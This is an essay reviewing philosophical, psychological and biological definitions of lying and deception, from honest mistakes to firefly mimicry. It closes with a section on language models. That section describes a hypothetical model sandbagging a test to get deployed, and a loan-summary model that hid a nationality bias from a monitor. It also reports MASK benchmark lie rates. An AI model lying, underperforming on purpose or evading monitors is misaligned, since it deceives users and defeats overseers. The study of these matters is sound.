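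The evidence now favours the view that a lie need not be false, at least in English. But in most of these experiments, between a fifth and a third of participants disagreed, even when the question was simple. With that much disagreement, the would-be lie is not a clear case, so it cannot refute either the traditional definition or a stricter one that requires falsehood.

In 1981, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay had offered a possible explanation for the disagreement. They proposed that lying has no exact list of conditions and that a statement is a better or worse example of a lie depending on how many of three features it has: it is false, the speaker disbelieves it, and the speaker intends to deceive. In one of their stories, a girl who wants to miss a test tells her mother that she is sick, and then turns out to have measles. Of 68 people, 50 thought that she had lied and 14 thought that she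 had not. Her statement has only the last two features, so on this theory it is a lie but not a typical one. Coleman and Kay's participants gave disbelief the most weight and falsehood the least, which also explains why an honest mistake seems so unlike a lie.

### Children and speakers of other languages

Young children judge these cases differently from adults. Abigail Strichartz and Roger Burton (1990) showed puppet plays to children of several ages and 30 adults, and asked whether a puppet had told a lie, the truth or something else. Preschoolers and first graders considered only whether the statement was true, so they counted an honest mistake as a lie but not an attempted lie that turned out to be true. Fifth graders had begun to take the speaker's belief into account, and adults gave it more weight than anything else.

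Some adults give the same answers as the younger children, so these answers are not always a sign that someone is still learning the word. *On trying and lying* (Danziger, 2010) studied the Mopan Maya of Central America, who interpret what people say without reference to the speaker's intentions. According to the summary in *Lying* (Erut, 2021), Mopan participants called a false statement a lie even when the speaker was sincere, and did not call a true statement a lie even when the speaker meant to deceive. American participants gave the opposite answer in both cases.

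*A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie* used stories modelled on Coleman and Kay's and found that Indonesian and Chinese respondents disregarded the speaker's belief and considered whether the statement was actually false.

Another, narrower exception concerns predictions. In a story Erut describes, a doctor tells a patient with incurable cancer that she has less than a year to live. Nobody with her diagnosis has ever survived longer, but two years later she is still alive. Most speakers of Shuar-Achuar, in Ecuador, agreed that the doctor had lied. *Lying about the future* (Erut, Smith and Barrett, 2023) compared them with people in twelve other countries and with other Ecuadorians, and found this way of judging predictions only among the Shuar-Achuar. The researchers attribute it to a norm against claiming to know the future. The same participants did not think that a mayor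 had lied when he promised to attend an event but was prevented by an earthquake, because a promise does not claim certainty about what will happen. On this explanation, the doctor did wrong by presenting a forecast as knowledge, so his statement is not purely an honest mistake. The Shuar-Achuar may still agree with everyone else about someone who misreads a timetable.

Translation may account for some of the other differences. Erut notes that Japanese and Korean have no simple way to distinguish lying from unknowingly saying something false. If a language has one word for both, asking whether someone "lied" may mean asking whether they said something untrue, and "yes" is then the right answer about an honest mistake. In that case, the Mopan and American participants are answering questions about two concepts rather than disagreeing about one, and each concept needs its own definition.

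An honest mistake is therefore clearly not a "lie" in English, but it might be covered by some words that dictionaries translate as "lie". In any language, people need to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate falsehoods to know whether better information would stop a speaker from making false statements.

### Deception in a causal game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception that one can check by calculation. Ward had developed it with Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli. It applies to causal games, which are causal models where some of the variables are agents' decisions and others are their payoffs. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

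1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about φ; and
3. S does not believe φ.

Under this definition, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. The definition does not refer to thoughts or feelings.

Intention depends on an agent's reasons for choosing one policy over another. If an agent S would be willing to switch to the other policy if an outcome were guaranteed either way, then that outcome is S's reason for not switching, and S intends to cause it. For example, a man who takes an umbrella only to stay dry would be willing to leave it at home if he were certain to stay dry anyway.

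The paper illustrates the definition with a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only S knows which it is. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and nothing otherwise. S gets 2 points if T does not attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

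Suppose that S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone. When T sees S defend, it learns nothing, because S would have defended anyway. S is probably strong, so T should not attack. A weak S gets 2 points by defending, since T leaves it alone, and only 1 by retreating, since T attacks. The alternative for S is an honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Its average payoffs are:

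always defend: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9

honest policy: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

Suppose S is weak and defends, and let φ be "S is strong". T leaves S alone. It would have done the same if it had seen that S was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore believes φ, which is false.

To check S's intention, suppose that T will never attack. S then gets 3 points from the honest policy whether it is strong or weak, but still averages 2.9 from always defending. S would switch to the honest policy, so preventing an attack was its reason for always defending. S therefore intentionally causes T's decision not to attack.

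The remaining condition is that S does not believe φ, the proposition that S is *strong*. The paper instead states that S does not believe it is *weak*, which looks like a slip. S would believe that it is strong only if it would act differently on observing that it was weak. S defends in either case, so it does not believe φ, and all three conditions hold.

By the same test, S does not believe that it is weak either. The printed sentence is therefore true, but the definition requires a different one. Oddly, S has no belief about its strength under this definition because it never acts on the information, even though it has observed that it is weak and, in the ordinary sense, knows it.

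The definition can still count S as a deceiver because it requires only that S lack the belief, not that S believe the opposite. Carson's definition of deceiving also covers someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades a friend that it is, when in fact the bridge is dangerous. Mahon's traditional definition does not cover this case, because the speaker does not think the bridge is unsafe.

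### The honest mistake in a game

A second game in the paper is a good setting for an honest mistake. T bets on which of three numbers, 0, 1 or 2, has come up. Only S sees the number, and S sends T a report. Nine times out of ten, S gains only if T bets correctly. The rest of the time, S can gain more if T bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2.

The signaller in the paper never misreads the number, but suppose it does. On one of the ordinary occasions, S mistakes a 0 for a 1 and reports 1, and T bets on 1. T has a false belief, and S intended to cause T's bet, since its only reason for sending the report was to influence the bet. But S believes the number is 1, because it acts as though it had observed a 1 and would have sent a different report if it had observed something else. The last condition therefore fails, and S has not deceived T. If S instead saw the 0 correctly on one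 of the rarer occasions and reported 1 to profit from the wrong bet, the definition would count the same report as deception.

As with the traditional definition of lying, only the condition about the speaker's belief excludes the honest mistake. The definition therefore passes this test of what Artiga and Paternotte call the Error Condition, the requirement that a definition distinguish deception from error. Like the traditional definition of deceiving, it also implies that Ibbieta did not deceive the guards about where Gris was, because what they came to believe about that was true.

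Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train signallers that do not deceive. With no precautions, S learned a deceptive policy in both games. One precaution was to remove S's influence over T during training. This produced an honest signaller in the war game, but in the betting game S can gain only by influencing T, so it learned nothing. The other, called shielding, tested each new policy against the definition and rejected it if it was deceptive. This produced the best honest policy in both games. The games are small enough to solve by hand, and the program could check every possible situation, which might be impractical in a larger game. The results show that a program can apply the definition, but they don't show that the definition is correct.

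As worded, the definition does seem too broad, because it never requires S to cause T's false belief. Suppose a shopkeeper puts up a sign truthfully saying that umbrellas are half price. A customer sees the sign and buys one, but would not have bought it without wrongly expecting rain. The shopkeeper intended to cause the purchase, the customer has a false belief, and the shopkeeper does not share that belief, having not thought about the weather. All three conditions are met, but nobody would call this deception.

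The remedy is to require S's action to cause the false belief, as the traditional definition of deceiving does. This excludes the shopkeeper, because the customer expected rain before seeing the sign. It still includes the weak signaller in the war game, because T would not have believed the signaller was strong if the signaller had retreated.

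## Camouflage and mimicry: whether a deceiver must intend to deceive

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* attract males of other species by imitating the flashes of those species' females, and then eat them. The biologist James Lloyd described this behaviour in 1975, and *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) uses it as a case study of deception. But under the traditional definition, deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, so these fireflies don't deceive, because they have no intentions about what other fireflies believe.

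Artiga and Paternotte present cases like this as a dilemma. If deceiving is just causing a false belief, someone who misreads a timetable and passes on the mistake is a deceiver, which violates the Error Condition. Requiring an intention to deceive solves that problem but excludes fireflies and stick insects. These are deceivers according to both biologists and common sense, so the definition then does badly on the Extensional Condition.

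Artiga and Paternotte insist only on the Error Condition, so requiring intention is still defensible. But anyone who wants to include the fireflies needs another way to distinguish deception from error. The main candidates are the deceiver's benefit and the function of the deceptive trait.

### Misinformation that pays

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an influential definition of deception based on benefit. He used signalling games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver acts on it, and each gets a payoff that depends on the state and the act. Neither player needs a mind, and Skyrms applied the games even to bacteria.

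The information that a signal m carries about a state q is:

I(m, q) = log₂ (P(q | m) / P(q)).

Here P(q) is the probability of the state before the signal and P(q | m) is its probability afterwards. The result is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if less probable, and 0 if it makes no difference. A signal that doubles the probability carries 1 bit.

According to Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation if it makes the actual state less probable or some other state more probable. The first condition implies the second because the probabilities add up to 1, so the test is whether any state other than the actual one has become more probable.

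Skyrms counts misinformation as deceptive if senders send it systematically and it leaves them better off and the receiver worse off than if the receiver had known the true state. The sender's benefit replaces intention in this definition. If misinforming others benefits the sender, selection or learning will reinforce it, so the receiver is not misinformed by accident.

*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (Krstić, 2023) describes low-ranked male monkeys that sometimes give a leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join their group. The others flee into the trees, and the stranger stays out. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard might also keep out a rival, but only by luck, and monkeys do not systematically benefit from such mistakes.

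### The firefly's flash

In the blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* (2020), Zack M. Davis works through the firefly case with invented numbers. A male approaches a patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. Mates always flash. The table gives the male's probabilities before and after he sees a flash.

| What is there | Before the flash | After it, when mimicry is new | After it, once males have adapted |
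|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Only mates have flashed before the first predator copies the signal, so the male responds to the copy as if it certainly came from a mate. The probability of the true state, a predator, falls from 1/6 to 0, so he is misled on any reasonable measure.

Suppose that all predators now flash, and that males evolve until their responses reflect this. Half of all patches contain something that flashes, and two thirds of those contain a mate:

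P(mate | flash) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

The flash now doubles the probability of both a mate and a predator, so it carries 1 bit about each. When a predator sends it, the flash is still misinformation by Skyrms's test, because it makes a false state (a mate) more probable. But it also makes the true state (a predator) more probable, so someone who asks whether the truth has become less probable will conclude that the male is not misled, even though he flies down and gets eaten.

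### A bullet bitten and then withdrawn

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (2017) accepted Skyrms's general idea that a deceptive signal is a misleading signal that benefits its sender, but they rejected how he measured both misleadingness and benefit.

Their main example is an imaginary species with equal numbers of terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females. A female signals, and the male then chooses where to mate. Each pair of payoffs lists the female's first and the male's second.

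| Female | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal, M1, and aquatic females send another. A male who receives M1 can expect 5 points on land, 5 in water and 8 on the beach, so he chooses the beach. If the female is amphibious, M1 has raised the probability of a false state (that she is terrestrial) from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 points instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. M1 therefore meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception.

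But M1 amounts to "I am terrestrial or amphibious", which is true. Fallis and Lewis compare the case to looking for a ball under one of three cups. If you lift the third cup and find nothing, the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is empty, so a false state has become more probable even though you have only gained information. Similarly, the female has kept the male from learning everything, but she has not misled him.

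Skyrms's test also has the strange consequence that a shift in probabilities and its reversal can both count as misinformation. Suppose the first of three states is the true one, and some evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This counts as misinformation because it raises the probability of the second state, which is false. Evidence that moves the probabilities back also counts, because it raises the probability of the third state, which is false too.

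Two further games raise problems for measuring benefit against what the sender would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one, a female gets 4 points from a misleading signal and would get nothing if the male knew the truth, so Skyrms's definition counts her as benefiting. But she could get 12 points from another signal that misleads nobody. Females in her position average 4.5, so selection will make the misleading signal rarer, and its present use may be an accident. A definition that requires benefit in Skyrms's sense can therefore still fail the Error Condition.

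In the other game, the females have only two signals, and neither reveals that a female is amphibious. An amphibious female gets 5 points by passing as terrestrial and 2 otherwise. Selection favours the misleading signal, but Skyrms's definition does not count it as deceptive, because she would get 10 points if the male knew the truth. She cannot tell him the truth, so this comparison is irrelevant to why she misleads him.

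Fallis and Lewis proposed that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole. This gives a sensible result for the three cups but causes a problem with the adapted fireflies. The flash correctly rules out an empty patch and leaves the ratio of mates to predators unchanged, so it seems to make the male's probabilities more accurate. Fallis and Lewis conceded that the flash seems deceptive, but concluded that it was deceptive only when the mimicry was new and is now just sneaky.

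Birch (2019) objected in *Altruistic Deception* that biologists count mimicry of this type among the core examples of deception. It is also doubtful that the male is better informed in the way that matters. The probability of the right answer about whether a predator is present rises from 1/6 to 1/3, but the probability of the right answer about whether a mate is present, which is no, falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the male flies down because of this second change.

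A commenter on Davis's post gave a human example. A seeker asks a witness for the location of an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. The witness knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses are helpful, and the rest want to send the seeker the wrong way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says it is in the south. Because the seeker knows that some witnesses lie, the seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But the probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so the seeker goes south. This is an ordinary lie, and it succeeds even though it raises the seeker's probability for the true location.

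The verdict can also depend on how one measures accuracy. Fallis and Lewis left the choice open because they thought their argument did not depend on it. A logarithmic measure depends only on the probability of the true state, so it rates both the seeker and the adapted firefly as better informed. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the states, so a lower score is more accurate. It rates the seeker as worse informed, since the score rises from 0.75 to 0.89. With Davis's numbers it rates the firefly as better informed, since the score falls from 1.06 to 0.89. But if predators are rarer, with probabilities of 0.45 for a mate, 0.05 for a predator and 0.5 for nothing, the firefly's score rises from about 1.36 to 1.62, and the predator's flash counts as misleading. It would be odd if whether a predator deceives its prey depended on which measure we preferred.

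In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis (2021) changed their verdict on mimicry and called it a prototypical example of animal deception. They still held that the receiver learns something true, namely that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic. They offered a new account of a signal's content to explain how the receiver is nevertheless misled.

Davis summarises a suggestion by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett that a signal gets its meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Male and female fireflies of the same species both gain from finding each other, so the flash means that a mate is here. A predator's flash is therefore false, however common predators become. If the meaning depended only on how often the flash accompanied a mate or a predator, it would mean "mate or predator", and a predator's flash would always be true.

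Fallis and Lewis changed their definition of deception because of the firefly. They could have gone on denying that its flash deceives, but the usual judgment that it does was firm enough that they looked for a theory that agreed with it. They still required deception to mislead, but changed their account of how a signal misleads. The new account is difficult to apply to animals because it is hard to say what an animal's signal means. Birch thinks that animal signals have false content only in special circumstances, and that a definition of deception should cover more than those.

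### What a trait is for

Artiga and Paternotte propose replacing benefit with function, by which they mean the effect that explains why a trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so only pumping is a function. A function can come from a designer's intention, as with a screwdriver, or from natural selection, as with an inherited trait. On their account, something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation and it succeeds.

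This account meets the Error Condition without mentioning intention or benefit. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistakenly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms the others. But monkeys have alarm calls because the calls have often enough warned of real predators, so misinforming is not the call's function, and a mistaken call is a failure to perform that function.

The functional definition also covers mimics that send no signal. Some passionflowers have structures that look like the eggs of *Heliconius* butterflies, whose caterpillars eat the plant. The butterflies avoid what look like eggs, so the plant escapes the caterpillars. On one widely accepted definition, a signal works because receivers have evolved to respond to it. Butterflies did not evolve to respond to imitation eggs, and a stick insect succeeds when a bird doesn't respond to it as prey. Neither is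 signalling in this sense, so a definition of deception that covers only signals excludes both.

One can try to extend the idea of a signal to cover camouflage. According to Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, Fallis and Lewis treat twigs as "degenerate senders" whose interests never vary, so that a stick insect can imitate their signal. But this makes almost anything that an animal can perceive a signal. For instance, plants flower when the days get longer, but day length is not a signal from the sun.

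Artiga and Paternotte's second objection to rival definitions is that deceivers do not always benefit. People tell white lies that help the listener, and some of these leave the speaker worse off. People also tell spiteful lies that hurt both sides. If these are all deception in humans, a general definition should not rule out their animal counterparts in advance. Artiga and Paternotte had no real animal examples, so they invented some. In one, a few animals can detect a predator that the rest of their group cannot. They warn the group by falsely giving the alarm call for a different predator. The group escapes, but the caller attracts the predator's attention.

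Fallis and Lewis replied that such a caller does benefit in Skyrms's sense. The behaviour could spread only by helping relatives that share the caller's genes, and Skyrms meant to count this as a benefit. The reply works for the invented animal cases but not for human lies, and Fallis and Lewis accept that some human deceivers do not benefit at all.

A trait's history matters too. Gregory McWhirter has proposed that a sender deceives when it benefits at the receiver's expense by using a signal differently from the average sender. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that makes part of a population misuse a signal in this way. They regard the result as a collective error, because the misuse has not spread through its effect on anyone. Under their definition, the same firefly flash could be an error at first and deception many generations later, if selection preserved it because it misinformed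 others. This is almost the reverse of Fallis and Lewis's original view, on which the flash was deceptive at first and then ceased to be.

Artiga and Paternotte argue that recent selection is enough to give a deceptive trait a function. They are responding to the objection that such traits never last long enough to acquire one, because their victims keep evolving to detect them. For example, some male scorpion flies imitate females to obtain the insects that other males offer as courtship gifts. Not every male does this, and it might stop working if they all did, but the imitation is still an adaptation.

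### A white lie among birds

The functional definition relies on a notion of misinformation that Artiga and Paternotte deliberately left open. Birch pointed out that using Skyrms's test to fill this gap makes the definition too broad. Suppose a species has only one alarm call for two predators, leopards and eagles. When an animal sees a leopard and calls, the call also raises the probability of an eagle for its listeners, so it is misinformation by Skyrms's test. Producing that state of alarm is also the call's function, so the animal would count as a deceiver, although it is informing the others as well as it can.

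Birch's own definition looks at why the receiver responds. A signal sent in situation X is deceptive if it meets these conditions:

- The signal makes the receiver behave in a certain way.
- The receiver responds like this because the behaviour helps receivers in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable, and not because it helps them in X.
- The signal is part of a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because of what the receiver's behaviour achieves in X.

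Male fireflies approach a flash because approaching has led other males to mates, not because it has led them to predators. The predator's flash is deceptive because its strategy persists only through this response, and it remains deceptive even after the males have adapted. The shared alarm call is not deceptive, because animals respond to it by taking cover to escape both leopards and eagles.

This definition does not require deception to harm the receiver, and Birch found an apparent case in which the receiver benefits. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they feed their young, and the young learn to associate the call with food. After the young have left the nest, adults sometimes make the call just after an alarm, when they have no food, and the young move towards them and away from the predator.

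Birch is sure only that this deception is cooperative. It would be altruistic in the biologists' sense if it reduced the caller's lifetime reproduction, perhaps by drawing the predator's attention, but nobody has established that it does. Whether the call is deceptive also depends on why the young birds respond to it. If those that followed the call away from danger survived more often over many generations, escaping danger could become part of the reason young babblers follow it. The call would then stop being deceptive under Birch's definition, even though the adults' behavior hadn't changed. A deception that helps its victims may therefore tend to turn into an honest signal, which could be another reason such cases are rare.

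### Hiding and being mistaken for something else

In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte answer Birch by specifying that a deceiver causes a state that represents the world falsely, not merely a shift in probabilities. They also argue that deception is a kind of mimicry, reversing the usual view that mimicry is a kind of deception. A mimic partially copies a model, and the copy's function is to put an observer in the same state as the model would. The mimicry is deceptive if its function is to produce that state when its content is false. For example, a stick insect makes a bird represent a twig where there is none.

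The same definition is meant to cover lies. A liar copies what an honest speaker would say, so that the listener forms the belief an honest speaker would have produced. The liar's sentence need never have been spoken before. Artiga and Paternotte argue that allowing for this is not a special exception for humans, since one moth's caterpillar looks like a snake but not like any particular species of snake.

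Artiga and Paternotte's revised account separates the two main ways animals conceal themselves. In masquerade, a predator detects the animal but mistakes it for something else, such as a twig or seaweed. In background matching, the animal blends into its surroundings and the predator does not detect it. Artiga and Paternotte now hold that merely keeping an observer from learning the truth does not deceive it.

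| Case | Effect on the observer | Deceptive under the revised account? |
|---|---|---|
| Stick insect or sea dragon | Takes it for a twig or seaweed | Yes |
| *Photuris* female | Takes her for a mate | Yes |
| Moth or gecko that matches its background | Fails to notice it | Only if the observer forms or keeps a false representation, such as "no prey here" |
| Monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike and both taste bad | Cannot tell which one it is looking at | Usually not |

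Camouflage therefore provides two test cases. A definition of deception that excludes the stick insect has a serious problem, but one that excludes a moth on a tree trunk may not. Whether the moth deceives a bird depends on whether the bird has concluded that the trunk is empty or has not thought about it. That would be hard to find out, and Artiga and Paternotte say that not much seems to depend on the answer.

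Artiga and Paternotte's revised account, which requires deception to involve mimicry, may exclude too much. Some animals have patterns that make a predator misjudge their speed and direction as they move. Artiga and Paternotte's earlier paper counted this as deceptive, and it plainly gives the predator a false representation. But the pattern does not seem to copy anything, so the new account cannot count it as deception. Artiga and Paternotte could reply that it copies the appearance of an animal moving at a different speed, since they allow the model (the thing copied) to be nonexistent. But if models can be that abstract, it is unclear what requiring one still excludes. It might be better to keep the requirement of a false representation and drop the requirement of a model.

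The revised account also restricts deception to observers that can represent the world. Artiga and Paternotte make this requirement low enough for insects to meet, and leave open whether bacteria meet it. If bacteria do not, apparent deception among them is not deception.

### Can people deceive without intending to?

Krstić applies the functional account to people. He calls behaviour deceptive if its function is to mislead, and deceitful if the deceiver also intends to mislead. The predatory firefly is deceptive but not deceitful. She flashes because prey then comes to her, and she has no idea that it comes because it is mistaken. Krstić thinks people's behaviour is also often deceptive without being deceitful.

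Krstić's best example is belladonna, a poisonous plant that women in Renaissance Venice used to enlarge their pupils because large pupils were considered beautiful. Modern studies have found that people's pupils widen when they look at someone they find sexually attractive, and that men are most attracted to women with large pupils. Krstić concludes that belladonna worked by giving a false impression of arousal. The women could not have intended this, since nobody knew about the effect at the time, but he thinks they deceived their admirers anyway. He says the same of some job candidates who follow the advice not to "be yourself" and think only about getting the job.

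The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that some keys were on Mele's desk, wrongly believing they were. Mele holds that in one standard sense he deceived his son, though not intentionally. Krstić denies that such an honest mistake is deception, because the function of sincerely reporting a belief is not to mislead.

Krstić considers the objection that his argument is circular because it uses the examples to support the functional definition and the definition to show that the examples are deception. He replies that Skyrms's and Birch's definitions also count them as deception. This shows that the biological definitions agree with one another, but someone who thinks human deception requires intention already denies that they apply to people, and will say that the women misled their admirers without deceiving them. The examples are borderline cases, so they cannot refute the intentional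 definition.

Another weakness of the belladonna example is that an admirer might find large pupils beautiful without getting the impression that the woman is aroused. In that case he has no false belief and nobody has misled him, even if his taste evolved because large pupils used to indicate arousal.

Self-deception provides a better argument for the functional view. If deceiving requires intention, people who deceive themselves must intend to make themselves believe something they already think is false, and must not notice that intention. If deceiving requires only a function, a habit of thought could mislead a person without their knowledge because misleading them relieves anxiety. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* develops this idea into a single account of biological deception, human deception and self-deception. Elsewhere, Krstić calls the functional analysis "currently our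 best theory of deception".

### One concept or two

Those who think deception requires intention can accept everything biologists say about fireflies and still keep their definition, by holding that "deception" has one sense for people and another for biology. Altruism is a helpful comparison, which Birch also draws. Some diseased ants leave the nest to die alone, which protects the rest of the colony from infection. Biologists call this altruistic without implying that the ants care about them. Calling fireflies deceptive need not refute the view that human deception involves intention, just as nobody thinks the ants refute the view that human altruism involves concern for others.

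Birch treats biological deception as a technical term. He wants a definition that includes the examples biologists regard as central and helps them find new ones, and he gives little weight to whether it fits ordinary intuitions. That removes much of the reason to look for one definition for both subjects. Davis quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's suggestion that there may be "no neat, unitary concept" behind our judgments about deception.

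Artiga and Paternotte argue for a single concept of deception partly because biologists already use their intuitions about human deception to decide which animals deceive. But people can extend a word by analogy without the two uses sharing a definition. Computer viruses, for example, were named for their resemblance to biological ones, and biologists don't need a definition of "virus" that covers both.

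The disagreement over whether deception requires intent is smaller than it looks. Artiga and Paternotte use Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship as an example of human deception. On their account, the statement had the function of causing a false belief because Clinton intended it to. In most human cases, then, their definition depends on intention just as the traditional one does. They describe one concept with two possible sources of function, while their opponents see two concepts. On either view, one still needs to know where the function comes from, because it affects what the deceiver can do next. For example, a liar can make up a new story when the first one fails, which a stick insect cannot do with its disguise when a bird sees through it.

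## Applying the deception cases to language models

Distinguishing a lie from an honest mistake requires knowing what the speaker believes. We usually have a good idea of what a person believes, but it is much harder to say what a language model believes or whether it is trying to mislead anyone. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have the beliefs and intentions that lying traditionally requires.

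This is a practical problem for researchers who want to build deception detectors, which might use a model's internal activity to reveal that it is trying to deceive. To check whether a detector works, they have to test it on examples known to be deceptive and examples known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field does not yet have such examples. They agree that models often say misleading things, but think that most of the cases collected so far have another plausible explanation.

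### Reflex or strategy

Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from simpler kinds of deception by adapting a scheme that Robert Mitchell proposed for animals.

| Level | How it misleads | Human or animal example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | By its form, which it cannot switch off | A stick insect | An image generator whose training rewarded pictures that another network could not tell from real ones |
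| Conditioned | By reacting to a cue, through instinct or training | An opossum playing dead; a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden | A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice |
| Tactical | By acting because of the effect on somebody's beliefs | A poker player bluffing | A model that does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

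Mitchell separated innate from learned reactions, but the distinction has no obvious counterpart in a language model, so the middle level covers both. The scheme also avoids the dispute about whether a stick insect really deceives, because even if it does, it is no use for testing a detector of strategic deception.

Conditioned and tactical deception can look identical, so telling them apart requires a counterfactual test of whether the behaviour would change if the target's beliefs were different. If the dog whines even when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door, but if it gives up or tries something else, it may be responding to what the owner thinks. A poker player likewise stops bluffing against an opponent who has seen the cards.

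A change in behaviour is not conclusive, because the dog might only have learned that whining fails when its owner frowns. Bennett's unity condition suggests also checking whether the dog responds to many different signs of the owner's doubt. If it responds to all of them, the owner's belief is the only thing that unites the episodes.

The distinction is hard to draw in practice. In one example, a model summarises loan applications, and a second copy of the model decides whether to grant each loan after reading only the summary. The developers deliberately rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, and the monitor did not detect this.

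The model may have planned to hide its bias from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to find out. One could start by telling the model that the monitor is switched off. It might then mention nationality openly if it had been choosing its words to fool the monitor, but it would go on writing as before if it only had a habit.

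### Comparing a statement with a belief

MASK, a large-scale benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether models lie (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, *The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). Ren, Agarwal and colleagues designed it because many supposed tests of honesty measured accuracy, so a model could look more honest just by knowing more facts. Their definition of lying is close to the traditional one and also requires an intention to make the receiver believe the statement.

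Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to say something false, for instance by giving it a job in which the truth would be embarrassing.
2. Separately, they ask it a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two related questions. If all the answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief.
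3. Another language model works out what the statement and the belief each imply about the proposition, and a program compares the two.

A model has lied if its statement conflicts with its belief. A false statement that matches a false belief is an honest mistake, not a lie. Evasive answers and answers from a model that has no consistent belief do not count as lies either.

Of the ten models in MASK's main results, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 per cent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so MASK does separate lying from ignorance, as intended.

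The benchmark by Ren and colleagues does less to establish intention. They explain that they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in each answer. Afterwards, they asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the model could recognise its false statements as false, but it does not show that the model intended to deceive, since an actor would also admit after a play that the lines were untrue.

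MASK's focus on one proposition causes other errors. In one example, a church's staff know that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks the model whether they know. The model says yes, but invents reassuring claims that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary and that a professional pest control firm is dealing with them. MASK does not count this as a lie because the proposition was only that the staff knew. When Smith and colleagues had a language model judge whole conversations, it often found lies in answers that MASK had labelled honest. MASK does not count lies of omission either. One of its creators acknowledged on LessWrong that these count as evasion, even though they can manipulate what a user believes.

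### Role-play or deceit

Most language models are trained to be honest assistants, so researchers often get them to say false things by putting them in a fictional situation. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that an incident has occurred, and the President asks whether there was a breach.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if it were writing a novel. It described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President, then assured him that the documents were safe. MASK counts the answer as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader, and Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in the situation.

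They showed several Google models the system prompts that set up MASK's scenarios, along with prompts from real applications, and asked whether each was likely to occur in real use. All the models except Gemma, the smallest, judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. When asked what job the author of a prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety researcher or engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

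This is suggestive, but asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may create a doubt that was absent when it answered the President. The stage directions in Gemini's answer are better evidence, because Gemini wrote them without being asked about realism.

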